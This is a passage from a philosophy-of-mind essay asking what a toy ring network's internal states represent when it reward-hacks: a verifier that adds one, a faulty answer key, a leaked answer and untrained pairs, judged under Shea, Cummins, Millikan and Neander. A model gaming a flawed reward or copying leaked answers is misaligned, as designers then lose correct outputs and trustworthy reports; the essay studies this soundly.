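Shea offers two ways to choose between candidates like these. The first is to consider how accurately each correspondence held on the occasions that explain success. Its accuracy should match how often the behaviour led to the feedback that reinforced it, and need not be perfect. The second is an evential test of how the chance of success would change if a correspondence held more or less exactly. The correspondence whose accuracy affects that chance most is a good candidate for the content.

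Both favour the key when applied to the plain adder. The stopping point agrees with the key on 44 problems, which is also the number of rewards. Moving it from p6 to p2 for 3 + 3 would make it fit the key better and earn one more reward. On this reading, the plain adder misrepresents the key's answer five times. This verdict is uncomfortable because the plain adder is the only one of the three networks that always prints the right total. The verdict follows from treating reward as success, and it reverses if success means giving the right total.

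The network with an override is harder to judge. For 3 + 3, the circle stops at p6 and the other component prints 2, so moving the circle to p2 would not affect the reward. Damaging the circle on any of the 44 sound problems would lose the network a reward, but on those problems the total and the key agree. The circle did not contribute to the other five answers. So neither method separates the two readings on the problems where the total and the key differ.

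Shea's argument that an explanation is usually better if different components have different jobs can break the tie. Suppose one state correlates with an object's shape, another with its colour, and a third combines them to identify the object. Describing the states this way explains more than saying that all three indicate the object's category, two of them unreliably. Likewise, we explain more about the network if we say that the circle represents the total and the override represents the exceptions in the key. Then p6 correctly represents that 3 + 3 makes 6, the override correctly represents that the key lists 2, and only the printed answer is false.

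In the single-route network, moving the circle from p2 to p6 for 3 + 3 would make it agree better with the total but lose a reward. Correcting all five answers would reduce the rewards from 49 to 44. By this test, p2 clearly represents that the key's answer is 2, and that representation is correct. Both networks print 2, but only the one with the override has a state that represents 6 as the total of 3 and 3, unless the single-route network stores the total somewhere else. The structure also explains less in the single-route network, where turning the circle accounts for 44 answers and the other five must come from something more like memory.

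Experiments on small networks have produced cases similar to all three. In *To grok or not to grok* (2023), Doshi, Das and colleagues trained networks on this kind of addition after replacing some of the training answers with random wrong ones. In one setting, they trained on half of all possible problems, with 35% of the training answers wrong. The network learned the wrong answers but still solved nearly all the problems it had not seen.

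They then scored each neuron by how closely its weights followed a single repeating wave, the pattern that adding on a circle requires. When they removed the lowest-scoring neurons first, the network stopped giving the wrong answers but still gave the right ones. When they removed the highest-scoring neurons first, it could no longer solve new problems but still gave the wrong answers. This resembles an adder with an override. Adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights, produced something like the plain adder, which gave the true totals even for problems whose training answers were wrong.

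The separation is sometimes less clean. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained networks on a ring of 113 numbers, in some cases with wrong answers for 80% of the training problems. When they filtered each neuron's weights to keep only the strongest wave, the network solved nearly all the new problems, although its unfiltered output was badly corrupted. The parts they removed were mostly responsible for the memorized errors. They recovered much less of the rule when they tried to sort whole neurons into those that had learned the rule and those that had memorized errors.

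Whether such a network has one route or two depends on what counts as a vehicle. If a vehicle has to be a neuron, the rule and the errors share the same vehicles. If a wave spread over many neurons can be one, the rule and the errors have separate vehicles whose effects combine in the output. Shea's conditions allow a wave to be a vehicle, provided that later processing responds to it. The filter doesn't show that later processing does, because the researchers applied it from outside, and the network may hardly use a rule that they can extract. Liu and Lu also found that, without a filter, larger networks generally did at least as well on new problems as smaller ones, once both were big enough to fit all the training answers, which suggests that the rule does contribute to the answers. Both experiments trained networks directly on answers instead of using a verifier's rewards, so they show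 that these arrangements are possible but not how often reward hacking produces them.

### A leaked answer

The constant error and the faulty key are both flaws in the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) contrasts such flaws with gaps in the learning environment, where the scoring rules may be reasonable but an agent finds a way around the challenge, although the boundary between the two is fuzzy. Suppose the key is correct but a bug attaches the answer to each problem, and the network learns to copy it. The network's circle still turns to p5 for 2 + 3, but the circle has no effect on what the network prints.

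The circle still matches addition on all 49 problems, but the network earns 49 rewards even if researchers scramble the circle's points. Making the match more or less exact makes no difference to the rewards, so the evidential test gives the circle no support. The circle also fails a more basic condition, because the processing that leads to the answer no longer responds to relations among the points. This verdict isn't unique to varitel semantics, since Williams reports broad agreement among theorists that a system has to use a correspondence in a way that explains its success.

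Shea makes a similar point about Robert Cummins's imaginary driverless car. A pin moves along a slit in a card and steers the wheels, and the bends in the slit match the bends in the track. The car starts with the pin in the right place, and the wheels move the pin along the card as they turn. The car finds its way because distances on the card match distances on the track. If the car instead detected its position at every moment and set the pin accordingly, the pin would still be in the right place, but the car would not be exploiting that match, even though the card would look just as much like a map.

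The copying network's success is explained by the state that holds the copied answer until the network prints it. This state correlates with the attached numeral, the accepted answer and the total. Shea considers a similar choice for a frog that snaps at flies. A neuron in the frog's eye correlates with a pattern of light on the retina and, less closely, with flies. He holds that the neuron represents flies, because the behaviour results in catching flies and the pattern of light matters only because it correlates with them. By the same reasoning, the copying state represents the accepted answer, since the reward depends on that answer. If someone attached an outdated answer to a problem, the state would misrepresent what the verifier accepts.

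A network might keep adding as a backup and use the circle only when no answer is attached. Damaging the circle would then make no difference while answers were attached, so researchers should also remove them. Without them, a network that can only copy should get about seven of 49 answers right, as it would by guessing, while one with a backup would go on earning rewards.

The answer also depends on when the network uses the circle. Shea separates correspondences that a system is now set up to exploit from those it could easily come to exploit, and only the first kind can give content. A circle that a little retraining would bring back into use is of the second kind. But if the circle helped the network earn rewards before the leak appeared, it may have kept a function from that period.

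### Problems that training left out

A network can also misgeneralize under a sound verifier, like the earlier network that trained only on totals below 10. Suppose the designers want a network to give the distance between two numbers, but train it only on the 28 pairs in which the first number is at least as large as the second. The network learns to subtract by turning backwards. For 5 and 2, it starts at p5, goes back two places to p3 and prints 3. All 28 answers are correct and earn rewards.

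Given 2 and 5, the network starts at p2, goes back five places through p1, p0, p6 and p5, and stops at p4. Its answer is 4, but the distance is 3. The network is wrong about distance on all 21 of the problems that training left out, because for a pair with a gap of d it gives 7 − d, which never equals d when d is a whole number.

What p4 represents here depends on how content extends to cases outside training. In Shea's theory, a systematic structure can extend content to such cases. On his account, a rat uses the links among its place cells to plan routes. If someone added a new place cell and linked it to the existing ones, those links would make it represent a location, even if it had never fired while the rat was there. Shea also considers a person who learns to report how many things there are but never encounters a group of seven. The level of brain activity between the levels for six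 and eight would still represent seven. On the ring, 6 − 0 is the only one of the 28 problems with the answer 6. If training had left it out, p6 as an answer would still represent 6 because of its place on the circle.

So there is little doubt that p4 stands for the number four, but some doubt about what the four is supposed to measure. It could be the distance between 2 and 5, making four a mistake, or the result of subtracting 5 from 2 on the ring, making it correct. Both readings fit all 28 rewarded answers, and no change on the other 21 problems would have affected the rewards during training.

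The relation that the processing uses has the structure of subtraction rather than distance. Going back b places matches subtraction on the ring for all 49 pairs, but matches distance for only 28. Distance is the same in both directions, so 2 and 5 should give the same answer as 5 and 2, but going back gives 4 for the first pair and 3 for the second. On this derivation, p4 correctly represents the result of subtraction, so the network misrepresents nothing, even though it doesn't give the designers what they wanted.

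The derivation isn't secure, however. Shea also requires the relation in the world to matter to the system's task, and going past zero never mattered in any of the 28 problems. His own examples have an obvious continuation, since seven comes between six and eight, and a new place cell fits somewhere among its neighbours. Here there are at least two, and the inference from trained cases to untested ones works only after someone has chosen between them. Shea accepts that the contents of simple systems can be somewhat indeterminate, so it may be best to say that the state is indeterminate between the two, unless something beyond the rewards, such as the designers' intention, counts as part of the task.

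### Can a thoroughly hacked network be wrong?

In several of these cases, a network that earned all its rewards turned out to represent everything correctly, so one might suspect that varitel semantics makes a successful hack correct by definition. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke raised a similar worry about theories that base content on biological function. He imagined a creature that represents a predator 30 feet away as only 20 feet away, which makes it run faster and helps it survive. Its state seems both false and useful, so it seems that what a state represents can't depend on what benefits the creature.

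Shea asks why we should think the state represents 20 feet. If it only makes the creature run at a certain speed, and that speed is the best response to a predator at 30 feet, then on his theory it represents a predator at 30 feet, and the creature isn't misrepresenting anything. The state needs another use to make 20 feet plausible, so Peacocke has the creature also throw a stone, which it aims at 20 feet. Shea finds it hard to see how both habits could evolve together, since the stone would fall short. But he accepts that if a state leads to behaviour by two routes, each established in different circumstances, it can have two contents, and they can conflict. If there is only one route, the content is the condition in which the behaviour is beneficial.

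He compares this with a result in decision theory that uses a person's choices to work out how probable they think various outcomes are. On this method, someone whose choices meet certain basic conditions can't be systematically wrong about their own probabilities, because a different pattern of choices would imply different probabilities. They could be wrong only if there were something else to compare with their choices, such as conscious beliefs that they put into words.

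The network whose verifier accepts one too many fits the one-route case if it only prints answers. Then p4 occurs whenever the total is 3, and printing 4 earns the reward. By the reasoning about the predator, p4 represents that the total is 3, or that the accepted answer is 4, and both are true. If the network also hands out biscuits, p4 has been rewarded both in the biscuit task, when there were four children, and in the printing task, when the total was 3. If p4 represents the total in printing, its two contents conflict, as 20 and 30 feet do. If it represents the accepted answer, it stands for four in both tasks, and misrepresentation occurs when the network uses a sum to decide how many biscuits to give.

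The override is different because two components lead to one printed answer. Training could have established them at different times, for example the circle when the key was correct and the override after someone introduced the five errors. Even then, their contents need not conflict, since the circle's content is about the total and the override's is about the key. So the fact that two parts of a network favor different answers doesn't by itself show that either misrepresents something.

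So the suspicion is partly right. If a network uses its number states for only one thing, and a verifier has rewarded the same wrong answer every time, then those states correctly represent whatever explains the rewards. The network can still make occasional mistakes. For example, if a disturbance pushes it from p4 to p5 and it prints 5 for 1 + 2, it misrepresents the accepted answer and loses the reward. But the designers care about a different error, answering 4 when 1 + 2 is 3, and the contents of the network's states don't include that error.

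Systematic misrepresentation is possible even with one route, though. Shea mentions prey animals that run from noises, most of which don't come from predators. Running helps only on the rare occasions when there is a predator, and these occasions explain why the habit exists. The animal's internal state therefore represents a predator and is usually wrong. The ring network has no counterpart to the harmless noises. The verifier rewards it on every problem, so there are no failures for misrepresentation to explain. A network that responded to all problems in the same way but earned rewards on only a small share of them would be closer to the prey animal.

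Whether this is a defect in the theory depends on what we ascribe contents for. Shea wants contents to explain behaviour, and "it represents the accepted answer as 4" is a better explanation of why the network prints 4 than "it thinks that 1 and 2 make 4", because the second suggests that correcting the sum would help the network succeed. The printed numeral is still the wrong answer to the question. The theory is less helpful for finding out whether the network contains the right total in the one-route case, where the total and the accepted answer always change together.

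## Which success counts: the reward, earlier training or the designers' aim?

The verdicts on the ring network assumed that its task was to earn the verifier's reward. But a real language model first learns to predict text, where most sums are correct. A verifier with a faulty key may then reward the model for wrong answers, while its designers want true answers throughout. Text prediction and the usual tuning on ratings push a model most immediately towards plausible or pleasant text, and Goldstein and Levinstein note that neither puts direct pressure on it to represent the truth.

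When such a model prints 14 for 6 + 7, the answer counts as a success by the key but not by the designers' aim, and as a prediction of text it is merely unusual. Many conflicts between number structure and reward are therefore also conflicts between two standards of success. The adding network's row of patterns may fit the totals because early training favoured correct sums, while the printed 14 fits a key that came later.

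### Why present behaviour can't define error

Shea argues against defining success only by what a network reliably does now, though that would be simpler. He imagines two machines that have come together by pure chance. Catcher reliably catches passing objects, adjusting its reach as they move. Misser does the same except that it reaches slightly too far, so objects glance off the edge of its hand. If success were whatever a system reliably brings about, Misser's misses would count as successes and an occasional catch would count as a mistake.

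Suppose that a chance alteration makes Catcher behave exactly like Misser. When the next object glances off its hand, Catcher is either failing to catch or succeeding at missing, and we can't tell which from its present behaviour. Shea also mentions a guided missile that consistently misrepresents its own location and so always lands a kilometre north of its target. If we judged by present behaviour alone, the missile would be aiming a kilometre north and would have made no mistake.

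Future success is no better guide to what the network represents. Some philosophers define a function as an effect that will tend to help an organism survive or reproduce. Shea objects that almost any effect would help in some circumstances, and that a future benefit can't explain why a system behaves as it does now. The first objection is especially strong when a verifier gives the rewards. For any numeral the network might print for 6 + 7, someone could write a key that rewards it, so every possible answer would have a claim to be the right one.

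Shea therefore relies on the past. So do the overwhelming majority of philosophers who base content on function, according to *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*. The past he needs can be very short. In another of his examples, an earthquake in an engineer's workshop happens to assemble a device that moves along a bench and always stops at one spot, where there is a power source. At first, nothing it does counts as success or failure. Once it has recharged there, reaching the spot is part of the reason it is still running. If electrical noise then makes it stop somewhere else, it has failed. Similarly, Catcher needs only a little experience of catching, with feedback, before its later misses count as errors.

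### Functions from learning

In Shea's theory, a system produces an outcome robustly if it does so in response to a range of inputs and under a range of relevant conditions. Unless a designer intended the outcome, it is a task function only if it has also been stabilized by natural selection, by learning from feedback, or by its contribution to an organism's survival. Of these, only learning seems to apply to a neural network.

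The feedback doesn't need to have biological value. A person in an experiment may learn to press a different key for each of two images because the right key earns points. The points explain the habit even if we don't explain why they matter to the person. A verifier's ones and zeros can presumably explain what a network learns in the same way. Bourrat (2021) quotes a broader definition by Justin Garson, on which a function is whatever activity contributed to a trait's differential reproduction or retention within a population. This seems to fit the network if its possible answers to a problem count as a population, because training makes the rewarded answer more probable at the expense of the others.

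The three processes can favour different outcomes. In Shea's example, a rat learns to press a lever that stimulates the reward centres of its brain. Learning gives the lever pressing a function, although it is bad for the rat's reproduction and doesn't help it survive. Shea accepts that a system can then have different contents relative to different task functions, but he thinks representational explanations have less merit in such cases than when the processes agree.

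A network that hacks its reward is much like the rat. But the rat's lever pressing conflicts with a standard set by natural selection, whereas the network's earlier and later standards both come from learning. To choose between them, we need to know whether one period of learning can cancel the standard set by another.

### A key that goes wrong

Suppose that 90% of the pages in a model's pre-training text that add 6 and 7 give 13, and the rest give 14. A model that predicts this text well will print 14 about 10% of the time. Training with a verifier that has a correct answer key and rewards only 13 then lowers the chance of 14 to 2%. Next, someone replaces the key with one that accepts only 14.

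A simple learning rule is enough to work out what happens next. Let p be the chance that the model prints 14, and assume that it otherwise prints 13. Whenever an answer earns a reward, the rule raises the logarithm of that answer's odds by 0.1 times the chance of the other answer. An answer without a reward changes nothing. With the faulty key, the model earns a reward with probability p, so on average each attempt raises the log-odds of 14 by

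0.1 × p × (1 − p).

Treating this as a smooth change gives the following approximate figures.

| Chance of printing 14 | Attempts since the key changed | Rewards for printing 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 0 |
| 4% | 264 | 7 |
| 10% | 435 | 18 |
| 50% | 568 | 49 |
| 90% | 700 | 151 |
| 98% | 1,135 | 568 |

The answer key changes at once, but the model's answers change slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The start is slow because the model can earn a reward for 14 only when it happens to print it. After 435 attempts with the faulty key, the chance of 14 is back at 10%, where pre-training left it. In this simplified model the behaviour is the same at both times, but the explanation is different. After pre-training, the model prints 14 because one page in ten gave 14. After the 435 attempts, eight of the ten percentage points are due to rewards for printing 14. As with Catcher, present behaviour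 doesn't determine whether the answer is a mistake.

The model's task while the answer key was accurate determines when 14 stops being an error. If its task was to give the accepted answer, 14 became correct and 13 became wrong as soon as someone replaced the key, before anything in the model had changed. Shea's remarks on a macaque reaching for a grape lend this reading some support. Moving its arm and getting the grape both help to explain why the macaque keeps reaching, but only getting the grape does so directly. Similarly, the model's reward depends directly on matching the key and only indirectly on the true total.

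If the model's task was to give the total, the first 14 after the change is an error that happens to earn a reward. Shea holds that a lucky episode doesn't begin to create a function unless something systematic explains the luck. Here the key explains it, because it lists 14 every time, so the first reward already counts towards a new function. After seven rewards the chance of 14 has doubled, so the faulty key accounts for about half of the 14s the model now prints. But it still prints 14 only once in 25 attempts, which is hardly robust.

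14 most plausibly becomes a correct report of what the key lists between attempts 435 and 700, when the chance rises from 10% to 90%. This has no exact starting point, since Shea takes both robustness and stabilization to come in degrees. So the change is sudden if the task was always to match the key, and gradual if a new task had to form. We can't tell which from the rewards in the sound period, because 13 was then both the total and the accepted answer.

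### Does the old function lapse?

Even if 14 is now a correct report of the key, the model may still have its old function of giving the total, and by that standard 14 would be wrong.

Biologists face a similar question about traits that no longer do what they evolved to do. A flightless island bird has wings because its ancestors flew, but it seems odd to say that the wings are still for flying. In *A Modern History Theory of Functions* (1994), Godfrey-Smith proposed that a trait's functions are the effects that explain why natural selection has maintained it recently. On this view, flight stops being the wings' function once it no longer helps to maintain them.

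Shea calls his own view a "very modern history" theory because it counts what an individual has recently learned. But his definition requires only that past consequences have stabilized an outcome, and he doesn't say when past stabilization stops counting. He also allows a system to have task functions it can no longer perform. Read literally, his definition lets the model keep the function of giving the total, so 14 is wrong by the old function and right by the new one.

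If we extend Godfrey-Smith's theory from natural selection to learning, printing 13 for 6 + 7 loses its function some time after 13 last earned a reward. "Some time" is vague, but a delay is necessary. *Rethinking Functions* describes an objection to accounts that tie a trait's function to what it regularly contributes to survival. If pneumonia stopped most people's lungs from supplying oxygen, such an account would seem to imply that lungs no longer had that function, just when they were most obviously failing at it. Similarly, if functions depended on present reward, printing 13 would lose its function as soon as the key changed.

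Whether the adding network's function ever lapses depends on how broadly we describe it. The network's faulty key still rewards the true total on 94 of the 100 problems. If the network has one function, giving the total, the rewards on those 94 problems maintain it, and 14 remains an error on the other six however long training continues. If it has a separate function for each problem, the functions for those six lapse. The broad description seems better to me because the network uses the same row of patterns for all the problems, and the rewards on the 94 help keep that row in place.

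If a verifier adds one to every total, as in the earlier example of the ring, no reward maintains the true totals, so the network eventually loses the function of giving them for any sum. Oddly, its wrong answers then no longer count as errors, although a network that gets only a few sums wrong can go on making errors indefinitely.

Schwartz points out another problem in *Proper Function and Recent Selection*: natural selection may not have favoured a trait recently even when its function is obvious. Every member of the species may have the trait, which leaves nothing to select between, or selection may have maintained it for some other effect.

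Both situations can arise in training. Under the simple rule above, a model that always prints 5 for 2 + 3 stops learning from its rewards, because the chance of any other answer is zero. On a strict reading of the modern history theory, printing 5 would eventually lose its function because the model had learned it perfectly. The row of patterns could also survive because it helps with subtraction, even if it no longer helps with addition.

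Schwartz proposes an alternative, the Continuing Usefulness account. If continued usefulness is enough, printing 5 keeps its function for as long as it earns rewards. Printing 13 stopped earning rewards when the key changed, so this account gives no reason to think it kept its function.

I think the recent rewards explain why the network prints 14 for 6 + 7, but not why it has a pattern, v13, between v12 and v14 that it reaches from 4 + 9 and 5 + 8 as well as from 6 + 7. If training on correct sums produced that arrangement, and the network still uses it to add, v13 can go on representing 13 even though the printed answer follows the key. If later training has changed how the network reaches its answers, so that v13 now only leads to 14, the earlier training gives us much less reason to say that v13 represents 13.

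### The designers' aim

The designers' aim stays the same when the key changes. Shea allows deliberate design to take the place of stabilization. An engineer could build a robot that finds a power source from any starting point and uses the energy to blow itself up. Feedback would never stabilize this outcome, but it is still what the robot is for. Someone could use a glow worm as a light-sensitive switch that turns on the heating after dark, a function unrelated to why glow worms evolved.

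Judged by the designers' aim, 14 is wrong before the key changes, just after it changes, and after a thousand rewards. Reward hacking is then a failure of the network as well as a disappointment to the people who trained it, which is close to how most people talk about it. We need the same standard for the missile. If it misses on its first flight, it has no record of hits to define its target, so we call the miss a mistake because its makers wanted it to land somewhere else.

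However, Shea requires even a designed outcome to be one that the system produces robustly. The adding network can satisfy this if it gave correct totals before the key went wrong, because a system can keep a task function that it no longer performs. But if its designers trained it from the beginning with a verifier that added one to every total, it may never have given correct totals. In that case, giving them was never one of its task functions. The project failed, but the designers' aim gives us no reason to say that any state inside the network misrepresents a total.

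The designers' aim also concerns the answers, not the states that produce them. Shea distinguishes designing a system to behave a certain way from intending a particular vehicle to have a particular content, as a programmer might intend a database entry to have. Nobody intended v13 to mean anything, so the designers' aim can affect what it represents only by setting the task that v13 helps to explain.

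The main objection is that this standard makes content depend on other minds. Shea says that functions from design don't meet his criteria for a naturalistic theory because they depend on the designer's mental states, and he leaves them out of his account of where content originally comes from.

If design sets the standard for success, the same output can also count as a success for one network and a failure for an identical one. Suppose two laboratories train the same network on the same problems with the same faulty key. One laboratory doesn't know about the fault, while the other put it there to study reward hacking. Printing 14 is then a failure in the first laboratory and a success in the second. Aims may also differ within a laboratory. The person who compiled the key wanted it to be accurate, a manager may have wanted a high score, and the company may mainly want satisfied customers.

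This dependence is harmless for someone deciding whether to rely on the network's arithmetic, because they can find out whether the answer is true without a theory of v13. It matters more if we want the content of v13 to explain the network's behaviour. The record of rewards explains why both networks print 14, and the difference between the laboratories' intentions adds nothing to that explanation.

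## What do other combinations of structure and success say?

In varitel semantics, structure and success together determine what a state represents. Some other theories use structure to determine what a state represents and function only to determine what it should have represented. Others hold that content depends almost entirely on success, or partly on what the person explaining the system wants to know. The ring network's four cases are enough to distinguish these theories: a verifier that accepts only the total plus one, a key with five wrong entries, a leaked answer, and pairs that training left out. Unless I mention another standard, success still means earning the verifier's reward.

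### Structure for content, function for the target

In *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, Cummins (1996) starts with error and uses it to work out an account of content. His main example is a chess program in an endgame, checking whether a king move would lead to stalemate. It needs to look at the position that a certain series of moves would produce, but its internal board shows a different position, which happens to be a stalemate. The program therefore rejects the king move for a bad reason.

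Cummins distinguishes the target, which is the position the program needed, from the content, which is the position its internal board matches. Error is a mismatch between the two, so the same board would have been correct if the program had needed the position it matches. Content depends only on structure, since a representation represents whatever has the same structure as it does. The target depends on function, because the part of the program that built the board has the job of supplying the position after those moves, and it keeps this job even when it builds the wrong board.

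Cummins's driverless car, which steers by a slit in a card, illustrates the difference. Suppose the slit has the bends of one track and someone puts the car on another. The card still represents the first track, because its bends haven't changed. But its job is to guide the car along whatever track the car is on, so its target is now the second track. The car leaves the road at the first bend where the two tracks differ. If a spectator paid the owner each time the car went into the ditch, the card would be profitable, but it would not be a better map of the second track.

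Cummins's chapter *More about Error* separates how accurate a representation is from how effective it is, which makes the theory attractive for cases of reward hacking. A map that leaves out many features may be more useful than an accurate one that would be unreadable at the size of an atlas page. A field mouse may do better with a quick system that often mistakes crows for hawks than with a slow one that rarely does. Cummins also imagines a trout that sees insects above the water exactly where they are, despite refraction. If its jumping routine already compensates for refraction, the trout will miss. We can't describe these cases if we define accuracy as whatever works.

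He adds that such a definition reverses the order of explanation, a complaint close to Godfrey-Smith's about success-based theories. An animal's internal map helps it because the map matches the terrain, not the other way around.

Cummins's version of the relabeling problem is a machine that seems to play chess badly. Someone could always say that it plays a different game, "schess", and plays it perfectly. If use determines content, any evidence of an error is better evidence for a different interpretation. In the same way, relabeling removed the mistakes of the ring network whose verifier accepted one too many.

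Cummins makes content independent of use. If p4 represents 4, it does so whatever the verifier accepts. When the network goes into p4 for 1 + 2, it has made an error if its target is the total, which is 3, but not if its target is the accepted answer. The same applies to the five errors in the key. For 3 + 3, the plain adder stops at p6 and so represents 6, which is an error only if its target is the key's answer. A true answer can also be an error, as when a student in Cummins's multiple-choice example picks a true statement that isn't the one that best describes the effect in question.

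On this theory, much of the disagreement is therefore about the target. We still have to decide whether the reward, earlier training or the designers' aim determines the network's job, but the content no longer changes with the answer. When someone replaces a sound key with a faulty one, v13 in the adding network still represents 13, and only its target might change. I find this more natural than saying that the same pattern gradually comes to mean 14.

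For the leaked answer, the theory gives the opposite result from Shea's. The circle still matches addition, so it still represents sums, although nothing uses them. Cummins gives a similar example from history. Galileo let the area of a figure stand for the distance a moving body covers. When acceleration was not uniform, one side of the figure was curved, and the area still represented the distance even though the geometry of his day had no way to compare it with other areas.

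If the target is distance, the network makes a clear error on the pairs that training left out. For 2 and 5, it stops at p4, although the distance is 3. Cummins would call this an unforced error because the network has a pattern for 3 but doesn't use it. If a user wanted the ordinary sum of 5 and 4, the error would be forced, since a ring of seven patterns has none for 9.

All of this depends on p4 representing 4, and structure alone doesn't establish that. Multiplying every label on the ring by the same number from 1 to 6, wrapping around at 7, preserves addition on all 49 problems. Doubling, for example, turns 2 + 3 = 5 into 4 + 6 = 3, which is correct on the ring. Under these six relabelings, p5 stands for 5, 3, 1, 6, 4 and 2, so the structure of addition rules out only 0 as its content.

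On Cummins's view, a representation equally represents everything that shares its structure. He thinks this is harmless as long as it doesn't make content indiscriminate. Millikan objects in *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes* that any chess position could match any other under some way of reading the board. So to tell whether a chess program has represented its target correctly, we need to know both the target and a rule for reading the board.

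Cummins could reply that a representation belongs to a scheme, which supplies the rule. He sometimes writes about schemes, and Millikan thinks his claims make sense only if he means a scheme that the system is designed to use. But then the system's function helps to determine both the target and the content. For the ring, we would find out that p5 stands for 5 by looking at what the later layers do with it. This seems to me the right method, but it gives up the complete independence from use that protected the theory from the schess problem.

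### Who reads the representation?

In her own theory, Millikan divides a system into a producer, which makes representations, and a consumer, which reacts to them. The honeybee that dances is a producer, and the bees that watch and fly off are consumers. A representation has the content that would explain, in the normal way, how consumers succeeded when they reacted to it as evolution or learning designed them to.

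She also requires a systematic mapping. The angle of a bee's dance corresponds to the direction of nectar relative to the sun, so rotating the dance by twenty degrees corresponds to rotating the direction by the same amount. The structure lies in the relations among possible dances rather than within any one dance. She criticizes Cummins for looking mostly at structure within single representations, such as the layout of streets on one map. Her version suits the ring better, since p4 has no internal parts that match parts of the number four.

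The two theories also differ about a map that is upside down for its user. For Cummins, the map keeps its content and may even match its target, although the user goes the wrong way. Millikan finds this peculiar because the map was meant to guide that user. On her theory, the producer's job is to make something the consumer can read by one definite rule.

Millikan has written that this kind of correspondence is the basic relation between a representation and what it represents, while function explains only how a representation can be false. Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, argues instead that function alone determines content in her theory. He compares two codes that bees might use for distance.

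| Waggles in the dance | Distance under the first code | Distance under the second code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 m | 75 m |
| 2 | 150 m | 300 m |
| 3 | 100 m | 60 m |
| 4 | 75 m | 150 m |
| 5 | 60 m | 100 m |

The first code follows a simple rule, 300 metres divided by the number of waggles, while the second follows no such rule. But if watching bees had flown the distances in the second code and found nectar there often enough, a dance of three waggles would have meant 60 metres. The requirement rules out neither code, since any list of pairs counts as a relation. Which code is correct depends on what the bees did and where they found nectar when they succeeded.

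A simple rule is still useful because it can cover new cases, whereas a list like the second code covers only the cases on it. Even if no bee has ever danced at exactly 84 degrees from the vertical, such a dance can still have a content, because the mechanism that worked for other angles also covers that one. Shea regards these points as clarifying Millikan's theory, not refuting it. They also protect the theory from the objection that structure is too easy to find, since it doesn't use structure to determine content.

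For the ring network, the circle is the producer and the layers that print an answer are the consumer. When the printing layers responded to p4 by printing 4, they succeeded because the verifier accepted 4, so p4 represents that the accepted answer is 4. On Shea's interpretation of Millikan, reward therefore determines content whenever it conflicts with structure. With the verifier that accepts one too many, p4 is correct for 1 + 2. With the faulty key, the plain adder's p6 misrepresents what the key lists for 3 + 3. The circle in the network with an override misrepresents it too, although the override prevents the mistake from being printed. The single-route network's p2 is correct. After the leak, nothing reads the circle, so it represents nothing unless an earlier use still counts.

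The answer for pairs left out of training is more definite here than in varitel semantics. The printing layers react to p4 in the same way whichever pair led to it, and all their successes with p4 came when 4 was the accepted answer. If the verifier would accept only 3 for 2 and 5, p4 is false for that pair. This holds whether subtraction or distance better fits the turning of the circle, because the consumer responds only to where the circle stops.

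Cummins's complaint about the order of explanation, which he directs at an idea of Millikan's, applies to theories of this kind. One reply follows from Shea's account. The bees survived because they found nectar where the dance indicated. The match between dance and nectar came before the success, so the order of explanation is correct. But Cummins has anticipated a reply much like this. If the match fully explains the success, and counts as representation only after a history of success, then being a representation explains nothing. By this argument, we could explain all 49 of the ring network's rewards by pointing out that the printed answers matched the key, and calling p4 a representation of the key's answer would add little.

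### Success that varies with the match

Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski (2017) give structure a larger role. They hold that a structural match causes success when changing the quality of the match would change how well the system does. Like other defenders of structural representation, they can appeal to maps. Artiga (2024), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, summarizes the reasoning that maps are clear cases of representations, so a mechanism in the mind that works as maps do has a good claim to be one too. A map's accuracy also affects its user's success. Moving one town slightly on a road map causes a wrong turn or two, and moving fifty towns makes the map useless.

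A practical advantage of this account is that researchers can test whether a finished network's rewards depend on the circle without knowing how the network was trained. They can gradually damage the circle and count the rewards. But someone still has to decide what counts as success, which matters in cases like the faulty key.

Suppose researchers scramble the ring network's circle completely and then repair it one problem at a time, starting with the 44 problems whose entries in the key are correct. At first the network matches the true total on about seven problems by luck and earns about seven rewards. Both numbers rise to 44 as the researchers repair those problems. If they then give the network the key's answers to the other five problems, it earns all 49 rewards. If they give it the true totals instead, it matches addition on all 49 problems but still earns only 44 rewards. So a better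 match with addition brings more reward until the last five problems, where only a better match with the key does.

For the plain adder and the single-route network, the account therefore favors the key, though only because of five problems out of 49. For the network with an override, changing the circle on those five problems makes no difference, so the totals and the key are tied. Shea breaks the tie by asking which description gives different components different jobs. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's dependence test doesn't break it by itself.

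The other cases have much the same results as in varitel semantics. Scrambling the idle circle after the leak doesn't reduce success, so the circle's match with addition isn't a cause of success. With the verifier that accepts one too many, success depends on the circle in the same way under both labelings, so the test can't distinguish them. On the 28 trained pairs, damaging the circle worsens its match with subtraction and with distance equally.

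Critics have asked whether the account separates structural representations from simple detectors. The heights of a thermometer's column are in the same order as the temperatures, and a heating system that relies on the thermometer does worse as that match gets worse. If this is enough for structural representation, thermometers have it, and the distinction is not very interesting. The natural reply is to add Williams's condition of causal sensitivity, which requires processing to respond to relations among the states. A heating system needs to respond only to each height separately, while a person using a map to choose the shorter of two routes responds to a relation between parts of the map.

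### Content from causes

Karen Neander (2017) looks for the content of a perceptual state in its causes. On her theory, the state represents whatever the perceptual system has the function of responding to by producing that state. When a toad snaps at a small, dark, moving object, the relevant state in its brain represents something about the object's size, shape and movement, because the system responds to those features. It doesn't represent the object as food. Millikan, who starts from the state's consumer, would include food in the content, since getting food explains why snapping has been useful.

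Neander then adds structure. Similarities among the states can resemble similarities among the things they represent, a relation philosophers call second-order resemblance. The states for red and orange may be more alike than the states for red and blue, just as the colours are. This helps explain how a system could represent things it hasn't encountered. A person who has never seen a particular shade of blue, but has seen the shades on either side of it, could still represent it, because the new state would fall between two familiar ones.

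For the ring network, the main consequence is that the key is not part of what the circle represents. The network receives two numerals and answers without any input from the key, which affects only the reward afterwards. So if training gave the circle the function of responding to something, it must be something about the pair of numerals. With the verifier that accepts one too many, p4 has the function of occurring when the pair totals 3, and it represents that total correctly even though the printed 4 is the wrong sum.

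This also avoids the uncomfortable conclusion about the plain adder. Its p6 has the function of responding to pairs that total 6. Since 3 + 3 is such a pair, p6 is correct there even though it earns no reward. The circle in the network with an override is correct for the same reason.

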